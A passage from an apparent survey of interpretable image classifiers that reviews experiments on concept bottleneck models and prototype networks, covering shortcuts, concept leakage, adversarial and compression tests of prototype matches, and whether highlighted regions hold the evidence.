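The theorem depends mostly on the last condition. If no definite shortcut fits the data, then by the theorem no uncertain mixture does either, so it is enough to rule out the definite ones. For small tasks with a known rule, software can count shortcuts before anyone trains a model, but nobody knows a rule that maps 112 attributes to 200 bird species. The first condition is also doubtful for photographs, since a bird's beak may be hidden.

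Under the theorem, learned concepts count as right even if their order is different or their values are renamed, as long as the head compensates, so the flipped digits count as a success. A person still has to compare the concepts with some labelled pictures to find out which is which, and this works only if the extractor distinguishes them. If it gives a 6 and a 9 the same value, renaming can't separate them.

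Bortolotti and colleagues tested the theory on three tasks. In the first, the model predicts the sum of two handwritten digits, and there are no shortcuts because it processes each digit separately. In the second, it predicts only whether the sum is odd or even, which allows many shortcuts. The third uses Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, which a logical formula sorts into three classes. The table compares the F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1, of a model given the correct rule and a concept bottleneck that had to learn its own. Neither model received concept labels. The researchers matched the learned concepts to the true ones as well as they could before scoring.

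| Task | Rule | Labels | Concepts | Learned head, given true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Given | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Sum | Learned | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Odd or even | Given | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Odd or even | Learned | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Clevr | Given | 0.99 | 0.25 | – |
| Clevr | Learned | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

On the tasks where the theory excludes shortcuts, both models identified the right digits. On the other tasks, the labels were nearly as accurate but the concepts were mostly wrong, even for the model that had the correct rule. Two other models on the odd-or-even task used only two of the ten digit values. One would expect this from an extractor that detects only whether each digit is odd or even, which is all the label requires.

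The researchers then tried the usual remedies on the odd-or-even and Clevr tasks. They trained models to reconstruct the image from the concepts, to spread their predictions over all concept values, and to give the same concepts for altered versions of one image (contrastive learning). They also trained the head directly on true concepts. Labelling the concepts improved results on every measure. The other remedies, alone or combined, did not improve the concepts or the head further, although contrastive learning stopped the extractor from merging different digits.

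These tasks are deliberately simple, and the odd-or-even label carries very little information about the digits, whereas a label that names one of 200 species is more informative. Even so, ordinary training produced shortcuts whenever the task allowed them, so they are not only a theoretical worst case.

### Concept values that carry more than the concept

Koh and colleagues trained their bird model on labels for every concept, which should prevent the extractor from swapping beaks for wings. Their jointly trained model still has a different problem, because its concept scores are numbers between yes and no, and the head can use their exact values.

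Suppose that crows and ravens both have black wings, and that the extractor gives "black wing" a score of 0.95 for every crow and 0.75 for every raven. Both scores are above 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect. A head that outputs "crow" for scores above 0.85 and "raven" for scores below it also gets every label right. Wing colour cannot distinguish the two species, so the head must be using information about the species that the extractor has encoded in the score. If a user looks at a raven, confirms that its wing is black and sets the score to 1, the label changes from "raven" to "crow", even though the user judged the concept correctly.

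Researchers call this *leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces its discovery to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used heatmaps to show that a concept predictor can be accurate without relying on the part of the image that shows the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a head can extract information about the label, or about other concepts, from continuous concept scores. One test for leakage gives the head only concepts that are irrelevant to the label and measures its accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends this test to the whole set of concepts, and illustrates the problem with a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

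Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with information theory. Let $c_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat c_i$ the model's score for it and $y$ the label. The mutual information $I(\hat c_i; y)$ is the amount by which knowing the score reduces uncertainty about the label, and $H(y)$ is that uncertainty to begin with. The leakage from the label into the concept is

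$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

For a collection of crows and ravens, the true value of "black wing" is always yes, so it gives no information about the species. The score, however, identifies the species completely, so the leakage is 1. A similar measure compares pairs of concepts.

The researchers then compared pairs of models with almost identical accuracy. In the most extreme case, both models identified the concepts and labels in images of simple 3D shapes with 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model's accuracy did not change, while the other's fell by 67 percentage points. The second model had been trained with a tenth of the weight on concept accuracy, and its head had learned to depend on values that the true concepts never take. In two other pairs, the leakier model's accuracy fell by 30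 and 14 points. None of these drops could have been predicted from concept accuracy.

Removing a large share of the concepts, so that the rest no longer determined the label, increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear head for a task with a non-linear rule increased it in 7 of 9. In both cases the head cannot compute the right label from the concepts alone, so training rewards the extractor for encoding extra information about the label in its concept outputs. Giving more weight to the concept labels reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight made the model perform badly on its main task.

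Newer designs tend to leak more. A *concept embedding model* replaces each concept score with a vector, which can hold much more information. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier result in which such models classified birds about as well with up to 90% of the concepts removed. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage from the label, based on a single run of each design, of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. A fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score is not evidence that the named concepts drive the decision.

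The exact figures depend on how researchers estimate the information. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure varied with the classifier they used to compute it. They validated the measure mainly on synthetic data. Rankings of designs are probably more reliable than the scores.

The surest way to stop leakage is to round each concept to yes or no before it reaches the head, and to train the head separately on true concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such rounding as an ad hoc limit on the information that gets through. Rounding makes the sufficiency claim easy to check, because the listed yes-or-no values determine the label, but it does not establish the meaning claim. An extractor that recognised the species and output its voted attributes, as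 the bird labels allow, would have zero leakage, because its outputs would contain no information beyond those labels.

### Whether leakage matters if people can correct the concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that critics have judged leakage too harshly. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model restricted to them has to be inaccurate. He trained two models on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. The model that used only those concepts classified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while the one that also had 500 unnamed features reached 73.3%. They predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.9% and 93.7%.

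He also argues that a leaky model can respond properly to correction if it is trained to do so. His method penalizes the model during training for wrong labels when the concepts have been set to their true values. With this penalty, correcting concepts raised the accuracy of the model with 500 extra features. For each species, an average of 4.3 of that model's five most heavily weighted features were also in the restricted model's top five, compared with 4.5 for two restricted models trained from different random starts. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0, and he found that some leaky designs hardly respond to correction.

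This is good evidence that leakage need not make a model ignore its concepts or use them in strange ways, but it does not support the sufficiency claim. The unnamed features account for most of the 26-point difference in accuracy, so showing only the 22 concepts leaves out information that many correct labels depend on. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial and replies that the restricted model's concepts cannot fully explain the label either. That is true of the actual species, but the restricted model's concept scores fully determine its own answer. Someone who has to audit that answer may prefer the restricted model, even though it is wrong more often, because she can see the reasons for its errors.

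Successful correction is also weaker evidence about a concept's meaning than it appears. When a user overwrites the value of "black wing", she bypasses the extractor. If the label improves, the head is using the new value sensibly, but the test does not show what the extractor had been detecting. Parisini and colleagues conclude that a bad response to correction proves leakage, but a good response does not rule it out.

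In concept embedding models, leakage can cause a label to improve after a correction. For each concept, the extractor computes one vector for "present" and another for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. Designers train these models with random corrections, which always select the vector for the true state. The extractor can therefore learn to put more information about the species into that vector than into the other. A user who corrects "black wing" then gives the head more information about the species, and the label improves for a reason unrelated to wings. Models trained on the bird photographs and on one synthetic dataset showed this effect, but models trained on three others did not.

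### What concept labels secure

Labels for the concepts are still the most effective remedy. If every combination of concepts occurs in the training data with correct labels, an extractor that fits them all cannot rely on a shortcut. When Marconato and colleagues compared remedies, concept labels prevented shortcuts in digit arithmetic and two sets of artificial scenes, but not in a dataset of real driving images.

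The difficulty is that the bird model's 112 attributes allow about 5 × 10³³ combinations, while its voted labels contain at most 200, one for each species. A flexible extractor could fit those 200 and output anything for the rest. Restricting the extractor helps, as it did with the digits, because a network that processes each digit separately can apply what it learned to any pair. It is harder to make a network predict the beak's attributes from the beak alone.

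Labelling also takes a lot of work. Recording 112 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs requires about 1.3 million judgements. Asking people only about the concepts on which several trained models disagree can reduce that number, as can anchoring each concept to a few labelled examples. Large pretrained models can supply labels with little human effort, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these models sometimes get even basic visual concepts wrong.

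Correct concepts do not guarantee a correct head. Bortolotti and colleagues showed this with a version of the odd-or-even task that left out every pair of an even digit followed by an odd one. A head could fit the remaining pairs by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's, which gives the wrong answer for the missing pairs. The researchers trained concept bottlenecks with different kinds of extra labels and tested them on both the included and the missing pairs.

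| Extra training | Label score, familiar pairs | Label score, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Head trained on true digits | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Extractor trained on true digits | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

An engineer who tested only familiar pairs would have found all four models about equally good. Labelling every digit in the training pictures was not enough to make the model reliable on new pairs, because the head had not been trained on them. The model was reliable on new pairs when it had both kinds of extra training. Even then, the head on its own scored only 0.69 when given the true digits of those pairs, and its score varied widely between runs.

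The missing pairs were only mildly novel, since they were new combinations of familiar digits. Concept labels give less assurance when the images themselves look different. Suppose a skin clinic has labelled the concepts for all its photographs of moles and then buys a new camera. One extractor might detect an irregular border by its shape, and another by blur that the old camera produced around such borders. Both could match every label the clinic has. To tell which extractor it is using, the clinic would need concept labels for photographs from the new camera.

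## Experiments on similarity: whether a matched part looks alike to people

The mole clinic can compare its extractor's output with concept labels, but a prototype has no label, so the user has to work out from the pictures what the two matched patches have in common. Several groups have tested whether patches that a network scores as similar also look alike to people.

### A requirement that runs in both directions

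In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues state that a pair of patches can explain a match only if the network's similarity scores agree with human judgment. A person must find two patches alike whenever the network gives them a high score, and the network must give them a high score whenever a person finds them alike.

The argument starts from how people use examples. Suppose one birdwatcher justifies an identification by pointing at two heads that look alike. A second birdwatcher can follow this only if she finds the heads alike for the same reasons. If she doesn't, the first can explain what he was looking at. A network's basis for a match is in its features, which nobody can read, so the pictures must be enough to explain the match. They can be enough only if the viewer's judgments of likeness agree with the network's measure of similarity.

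The argument concerns the reasons for judging two patches similar, but the requirement covers only the judgments themselves. Two birdwatchers can agree on every pair of heads they have seen, even if one judges by colour and the other by shape. They would disagree only when they met a head with the same colour but a different shape. The requirement rules this out because it covers every possible pair of patches, but this also means that a single exception refutes it. Probably no network satisfies it, so it is more useful to ask how often it fails and under what conditions.

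ProtoPNet's training has no term for what people see, so it gives little reason to expect that matched parts will look alike to people, or that parts that look alike will match. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which training works against the second expectation. One prototype of the chipping sparrow matches its wing. The field sparrow has almost the same wing, but a high score on it would count against the correct label, so the network has to learn to tell the two wings apart. Huang and colleagues then changed the head so that each prototype counted only towards its own species. With a ResNet-34 backbone, the average number of similar prototypes from other species rose from 3.9 to 8.5.

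### Moving a match with noise

To test the first half of the requirement, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on the bird photographs and chose test images that the networks classified correctly. In one image, a prototype showing a bird's head matched the head of the bird. They then looked for a tiny change to the pixels that would move the match to the bird's stomach.

Write $S$ for the cells where the prototype matched, $T$ for the target cells, and $s_k$ for the similarity between cell $k$ and the prototype. The search looks for a change $\delta$ that makes

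$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k \in T} s_k(x+\delta) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} s_k(x+\delta)$$

as large as possible. It takes 40 steps. Each step uses the network's gradients to move the pixels by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, and no pixel may end up more than 8 levels from where it started. People cannot see the difference. The network, however, now found the head prototype on the stomach, with a higher similarity than it had found on the head.

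The label stayed correct, partly because ProtoPNet's classification head doesn't use the location of a match. If a prototype's match moves from the bird's head to its stomach and still scores 5, the prototype contributes as much as before.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works on 200 correctly classified images for each of two networks. They tried to move each of the five most activated prototypes and counted the image as a success if at least one moved to any other patch. They succeeded on 99.5% of images with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. The success rate for a specific move, such as moving a head match to the stomach, may be lower.

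*Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) had already reported a similar failure in ProtoPNet's predecessor, which classifies handwritten digits. After an attack added noise to an image of a 2, the closest prototype was a 0. The noise could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, almost ten times the limit that Hoffmann and colleagues set.

A high similarity score does not guarantee that a person would see a likeness. But an attack on a birdwatcher's photographs is unlikely, and Hoffmann and colleagues concede that the result is "not overly surprising", since crafted noise is a known weakness of neural networks. Noise of the same strength, designed to change the predicted label, reduced the accuracy of both networks to 0.0%, so the matches are not obviously more fragile than the labels.

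Huang and colleagues tested the effect of random noise, which requires no attacker. They recorded which annotated body parts lay in a 72-by-72-pixel box around each match, added the noise, and checked whether the box still contained the same parts. Across five backbones, ProtoPNet's matches passed this test only 53.8% to 60.4% of the time.

The test is strict, because it counts a small shift that brings one more part into the box as a failure. The random noise was probably also stronger than the crafted noise. The result still shows that matches often move without anyone trying to move them, but it doesn't show that 40% of them jump from one end of the bird to the other.

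### Adversarial training as a repair

The standard defence against crafted noise is *adversarial training*, which trains the network on images with noise designed to cause mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues were not sure it would help, because it is meant to keep a network's labels correct, and the labels in their experiment were already correct. They trained two ProtoPNets this way and repeated the test.

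| Backbone | Training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noise aimed at the label | Images on which a match moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training cut the success rate by well over half, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 20 percentage points. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit, because each network's 200 test images came from those it classified correctly, and the birds that a less accurate network gets right may be easier ones.

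Adversarial training could also make matches more sensible on ordinary photographs. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that people often find the features of adversarially trained image networks easier to interpret, although this does not hold for other kinds of data. The success rates above measure only whether a match stays where it was, so they don't test this benefit. Even if the benefit is real, the adversarially trained classifier misidentifies more than two birds in five, an error rate few birdwatchers would accept.

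### Compression that the explanation leaves out

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the second half of the requirement with JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves faint artefacts that people hardly notice. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed all the training images of those species to 20% quality. A similar difference in compression could arise by accident if the images of different classes came from different sources.

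They then tested the networks twice, once with the images of the same 100 species compressed and once with all the original images. ResNet-18 scored 80.19% on the first test and 44.75% on the second.

The images of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole drop came from the species whose training images had been compressed. These species make up about half the test images, so the overall drop of 35 points means accuracy on them fell by about 71 points. If the network had classified about 80% of their images correctly with compression, its accuracy on them fell to about 10% when the compression was removed.

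Compression also made the task easier, because a network that can tell whether an image was compressed can rule out half the species. An ordinary ProtoPNet with the same backbone scored 75.75%, over four points less than the network that could use the artefacts.

A person reading the explanations could not have seen that the networks relied on compression. For a compressed test image, the display showed a patch of the bird next to a plausible patch from a training image, with a high similarity score. When Hoffmann and colleagues fed in the original image, which looks the same to people, the similarity dropped sharply, and the prototypes that had matched best were often no longer at the top of the ranking. They illustrate these changes with selected images and give no average over the test set, so the fall in accuracy is the stronger evidence of the reliance on compression.

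The compression in the bird photos is like the blur from the mole clinic's old camera, which could stand in for an irregular border. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that other kinds of noise, such as those typical of MRI and ultrasound, would cause the same problem, but they did not test them. They worry most about medicine because most people can spot an absurd match between two birds, while a doctor hoping to learn something new about a disease from the network has less to check it against.

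### Augmentation as a repair

If the network has learned to associate compression with certain species, the obvious remedy is to break that association. Hoffmann and colleagues trained new networks, compressing each training image with a 50% probability. Randomly altering training images like this is called *data augmentation*.

| Training | Test images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
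| Ordinary | Originals | 75.75% | 79.58% | 76.39% |
| Half the species compressed | Same species compressed | 80.19% | 82.14% | 81.08% |
| Half the species compressed | Originals | 44.75% | 46.12% | 49.60% |
| Random compression | Half the species compressed | 74.70% | 76.58% | 74.59% |
| Random compression | Originals | 76.32% | 77.70% | 76.30% |

With random compression, accuracy was nearly the same on both sets of test images. On the originals, it was at most two points below that of the ordinary networks, a much smaller loss than with adversarial training. The similarity scores of the top prototypes also changed much less between the two versions of an image. They still changed somewhat, and Hoffmann and colleagues say augmentation did not completely solve the problem.

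A bigger limitation is that a designer has to know what to augment. If she has never thought of compression, she won't add it to the training images, and she won't get the idea from the display. Even if she suspects compression, she can't restore images that were already compressed when she got them, so she would have to compress all the others to the same degree.

PIP-Net makes augmentation part of learning its prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek describe how it is trained to produce the same features for two altered versions of each image. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) report in *OPAL* that PIP-Net scores 89.7% on the random-noise test, against 56.7% for ProtoPNet and 75.9% for their own design. They suggest that PIP-Net's separate training stage for prototypes may explain its lead. However, ProtoPNet's figure comes from a ResNet-152 backbone and their own from the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny,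 so the prototype method may not explain all of the difference in scores.

### Matches that look right for the wrong reason

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tried to find out what a prototype responds to by changing one visual property of an image at a time. They shifted its hue, reduced its saturation or contrast, warped its shapes, or smoothed away its fine texture. If $g$ is the similarity between a prototype and a patch of the original image, and $\hat g$ is the similarity for the same patch after the change, then the importance of the property for this match is

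$$g - \hat g.$$

A large drop means the match depended on the property. To measure how much a prototype depends on each property overall, they averaged these drops over the training images, giving more weight to images that matched the prototype well. Without this weighting, the many images that lack the relevant part would make every property look unimportant. They also adjusted the five changes so that each moved the backbone's features by the same amount on average.

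They applied the method to a ProtoPNet with 78.3% accuracy. Saturation and contrast usually had only moderate effects, while hue, shape and texture mattered a great deal for some prototypes and hardly at all for others. Many results agreed with what a person would guess from the picture, but some did not:

- One prototype shows webbed feet. Hue mattered most and shape very little, and the closest matches from other species were birds with red feet.
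- Another shows a red eye. Hue mattered little, and the closest matches included birds with black eyes. What they shared was a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye.
- A prototype of the spotted catbird shows green plumage. It matched a patch of a different colour because both had a dotted pattern.

A viewer who saw the red-eye prototype matched with another bird of the same species would find the match convincing because both birds have red eyes, even though the network matched them because both have stripes. Only a bird with stripes and a black eye would reveal the difference. Matches that look right are therefore weak evidence for the meaning claim, especially if all the examples come from one species.

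The method also suggests that the two-way requirement is stricter than necessary. A birdwatcher who knows that a prototype responds to red feet can understand its matches even if the feet don't look alike to her. Her judgement of similarity needs to agree with the network's only when she has nothing but the pictures. But the description, like any result from querying a model, covers only the properties that someone thought to test. If a network relied on compression artefacts, smoothing an image might remove some of them, and the method would then report "texture" as important.

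It is also uncertain how far the scores generalise. Nauta and colleagues report no significant difference between the scores for training and test images, but they cite extremely small p-values, which would normally indicate one. The checks against real birds are more convincing, although they cover only a few prototypes.

### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

The network compares vectors, so changing the picture displayed for a prototype would not change the scores. Baniecki and Biecek used this to build accurate bird classifiers whose prototypes come from photographs of cars.

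The experiment used ProtoViT, a prototype network with a vision transformer as its backbone. Each of its 2,000 prototypes has up to four small patches. The similarity score is the sum of the patches' cosine similarities, so its maximum is 4. The researchers first trained ProtoViT on birds in the usual way. Then they ran car photographs through the trained backbone, found the car patches that best matched each bird prototype, and replaced the prototype's features with those of the patches. Because the replacements were not exact, they retrained the head to correct the errors.

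They did the same with photographs of bird species not in the training data. For comparison, they also tried a simpler method for cars, in which they randomly assigned the car photographs to bird species and limited each prototype's matches to photographs assigned to its own species.

| Backbone | Original bird prototypes | Unfamiliar birds | Cars, best match | Cars, assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
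| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 74.5% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% | 77.1% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% | 68.6% |

With the CaiT backbone, replacing every bird prototype with a car lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, and car prototypes did as well as prototypes of unfamiliar birds. The displays, however, were absurd. When the model correctly classified a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important item in the display was a match between the bird's eye and a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

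Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are not interpretable by design. They are right that accuracy doesn't show whether a prototype's picture makes sense, since the car version with CaiT is about as accurate as the original.

The experiment used car patches chosen because their features were close to those of the bird prototypes, which explains much of the result. If a car patch had exactly the same features as the bird patch it replaced, every similarity and class score would stay the same, and only the displayed picture would change. The closer the features are, the less accuracy the classifier can lose. High accuracy is therefore expected, and it doesn't mean that the network has learned to recognise birds by comparing them with cars.

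Retraining the head makes the result harder to interpret, because new weights on 2,000 similarities might separate the species well even if the prototypes were poor replacements. Tao and colleagues found something similar when their system recognised industrial parts equally well with real and random shapes. The random assignment of cars partly tests this possibility, because the replacements for each species then came from only about 41 car photographs instead of more than 8,000. Accuracy was 9 points lower on average, so close matches did help, but the networks still classified 69% to 77% of the birds correctly without them. Retraining the head with random vectors as prototypes would show how much of the accuracy depends on the prototypes.

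The experiment also does not show that the original bird prototypes were meaningless. The unaltered network may well match wings with wings. One of its wing prototypes was close to black car doors, which could mean that the prototype responds to any dark, smooth surface. If so, the car door would be a more informative picture than the wing, because viewers would not assume that the prototype is about wings. Baniecki and Biecek warn against trusting such readings, since people easily find a likeness when they are looking for one.

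A user would notice the cars immediately but would be much less likely to notice prototypes from the wrong species of bird, which lowered the CaiT network's accuracy by only 1.6 points. An engineer can prevent both substitutions by checking that every stored vector comes from a training image of the right class. PIP-Net isn't vulnerable to such substitutions because it doesn't project its prototypes onto training patches. Baniecki and Biecek also found that someone who controls a prototype network's training can plant a hidden trigger that changes the label without the cause appearing in the explanation.

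### Measuring likeness directly

None of these experiments asked people to rate a large sample of ordinary matches. *Engram Memory Network* (2026), which presents a new prototype network, calls human judgement the ideal test but impractical at scale. It instead uses LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic measures of visual similarity that tend to agree with human judgements.

These measures may be unsuited to comparing parts of different objects. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes BAPPS, a collection of about 484,000 human judgements that researchers use to check whether a model's similarity ratings for small image patches match people's. In its main task, people see a patch and two distorted versions of it, and choose the version that looks more like the original. A measure that does well on this task should rate a compressed image of a wing as similar to the original,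 but it could still be poor at judging whether the wings of two different birds look alike.

Researchers can also train a network to agree with people, but agreement at one level of detail may not carry over to another. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports that tuning vision models towards human judgements of how objects relate in meaning hardly changed their agreement with people on BAPPS. People can also judge the prototypes themselves. Elhadri and colleagues describe one method that selects and retrains prototypes using a model of human preferences, and another in which people remove prototypes that respond to the wrong thing. Both methods work poorly when a prototype mixes several concepts, because people then can't tell what they are judging.

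*Engram Memory Network* also includes a test that needs no human judges. The networks learn only broad categories, such as "fish", from a version of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The test then checks whether each image and the prototype the network matches it with share a finer label, such as "shark" or "trout", that was withheld during training. If the network responds to what the animal looks like, it should usually match a shark with another shark.

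The best earlier prototype network matched the fine label 19.5% of the time, and the new one 39.9%. CIFAR-100 has 100 fine labels, five in each broad category. The paper therefore gives the chance level as 1%, but a network that found the right broad category and then picked a prototype from it at random would score about 20%. By that standard, the best earlier network's matches carried almost no information beyond the broad label it had learned to predict.

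## Experiments on location: whether the highlighted region holds the evidence

People who judge whether two matched parts look alike compare what is inside the boxes. If a box is in the wrong place, they compare the wrong patches, even if their sense of similarity agrees with the network's. ProtoPNet makes its boxes by enlarging a 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph. This assumes that the top-left cell, for example, describes only the top-left corner of the photograph.

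### How much of the image a cell can depend on

The *receptive field* of a cell is the set of pixels that can affect its value. In a convolutional network, it grows with every layer. A filter three pixels wide covers three pixels. A second filter of the same width combines three neighbouring outputs of the first, so it depends on five pixels, and a third depends on seven. Growth speeds up when the network shrinks its grid, because neighbouring cells are then further apart in the photograph. A filter $k$ cells wide adds

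$$(k-1)\,s$$

pixels to the width of the field, where $s$ is the spacing in pixels between the cells it reads. Once a photograph of 224 pixels has become a 7 by 7 grid, the spacing is 32 pixels, and one more filter of width three adds 64.

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that computes the exact receptive field of every cell. In most of the backbones used for earlier prototype networks, the average field was 100% of the image, so every cell could depend on every pixel. The lowest average was about 70%, for VGG19. Yet ProtoPNet's heatmap highlights only the top 5% of pixels. The heatmap is enlarged from 49 numbers, and its smooth shading suggests more detail than they can provide. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) attributes any visible gradient to the enlargement.

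Carmichael and colleagues point out that swapping the rows and columns of the feature grid would be enough to break the link between cells and places. In ProtoPNet, such a swap would not even affect the label, because only the highest similarity counts. For any reordering $\pi$ of the cells,

$$\max_k s(z_{\pi(k)}) = \max_k s(z_k).$$

Two backbones that differ only in the order of their cells produce the same activations and class scores for any given photograph, but their boxes land in different places, so the scores cannot be used to tell which boxes are right.

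Ordinary convolutional networks don't scramble their grids like this, since each layer roughly preserves the previous layer's layout. A receptive field also covers every pixel that *can* matter, though distant pixels may matter very little. How much they matter in a trained network is an empirical question.

### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Sacha and colleagues ran their test on every bird in the CUB-200-2011 test set. They took the prototype with the highest activation and drew a box around the part of its enlarged map above the 90th percentile. Then they changed the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each designed to lower that prototype's activation. They report four measures:

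- *Location change* is one minus the overlap between the old box and the new one, where overlap means the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If a square box 70 pixels wide slides 10 pixels sideways, the overlap is 60/80 and the location change is 25%.
- *Activation change* is the percentage by which the prototype's activation falls.
- *Rank change* is the number of additional prototypes from other species that now have a higher activation than this one.
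- *Accuracy change* is the drop in accuracy between the original and the modified photographs.

The table gives averages over three training runs with a ResNet-34 backbone, before and after a training remedy that Sacha and colleagues propose.

| Network | Training | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, modified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
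| ProtoPNet | Ordinary | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet | Remedy | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | Ordinary | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet | Remedy | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | Ordinary | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoPool | Remedy | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | Ordinary | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |
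| ProtoTree | Remedy | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% | 78.0% |

An ordinary ProtoPNet's strongest activation fell by almost a quarter because of changes to pixels outside the region it highlighted. For that network, the claim that the highlighted region holds the evidence is false as a general rule.

Comparisons between networks are less reliable, because activation change depends on the similarity formula. Suppose a modification moves a cell's squared distance from the prototype from 0.0014 to 0.0124. ProtoPNet's similarity falls from 6.5 to 4.4, a drop of 32%. ProtoTree computes similarity as $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the squared distance, so the same movement lowers it by about 1%. ProtoTree's activation change of only 6.5% could therefore reflect a large disturbance, and its accuracy did fall the most. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet's good scores come from its similarity function,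 since removing its special training terms made little difference. If so, its matches may really be more local, or its formula may only be less sensitive to the same movement.

Rank and accuracy can change even when the boxes are right. Each box belongs to one prototype, and the pixels outside it include the rest of the bird. If the box is on the head and the modification alters the wing, a wing prototype should respond. Location change is also an imperfect measure, because the edge of a percentile box can move whenever scores elsewhere in the grid change. This may be why TesNet still showed a location change of 9% after the remedy, when its activation hardly changed. Comparing a single network's activation change before and after retraining therefore gives the clearest evidence.

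All these figures come from modifications designed to do damage. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) adapts the measures by adding random noise outside the box instead, which is a closer test of whether ordinary background variation matters.

### Training with the surroundings hidden

The remedy has two parts, a training penalty and *masking augmentation*. To compute the penalty, the network processes each image twice, once whole and once with everything blacked out except the region that activates a randomly chosen prototype of the correct species. The penalty grows with the difference between that prototype's two similarity maps, so the network learns to produce the same map without the surroundings. Masking augmentation adds one to six random rectangles of grey or noise to half of the training images. Each rectangle is between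 10% and 50% of the image's width and height.

On photographs of birds, masking alone cut ProtoPNet's activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its accuracy on the original images to 78.6%. The penalty alone, at its highest weight, cut the activation change to 2.9%, but it left accuracy on modified images at 66.5%, lower than with ordinary training. The penalty also lengthened training by about 40%. On photographs of cars, the activation change barely moved with masking alone, from 28.4% to 28.3%. Masking and the penalty together cut it to 1.3% and reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.0 to 1.4 percentage points. It is not clear why masking alone helps with birds but not with cars, so a designer would have to repeat the test on her own data.

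ProtoPool hardly improved, which Sacha and colleagues link to its similarity score. That score includes an average over the whole image, so training cannot make it fully independent of the surroundings.

The choice of backbone mattered about as much as the remedy. An ordinary ProtoPNet with a VGG16 backbone had an activation change of only 7.0%, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG's narrower receptive field. Carmichael and colleagues calculated that a cell in VGG16's last grid can still depend on about half the image on average. Some later designs deliberately limit the receptive field.

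### Encoding each region alone

Vision transformers need a different test, because information from any patch can reach any other from the first layer on. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) pass each region that an explanation highlights through the backbone without the other patches, and the classifier decides from the results.

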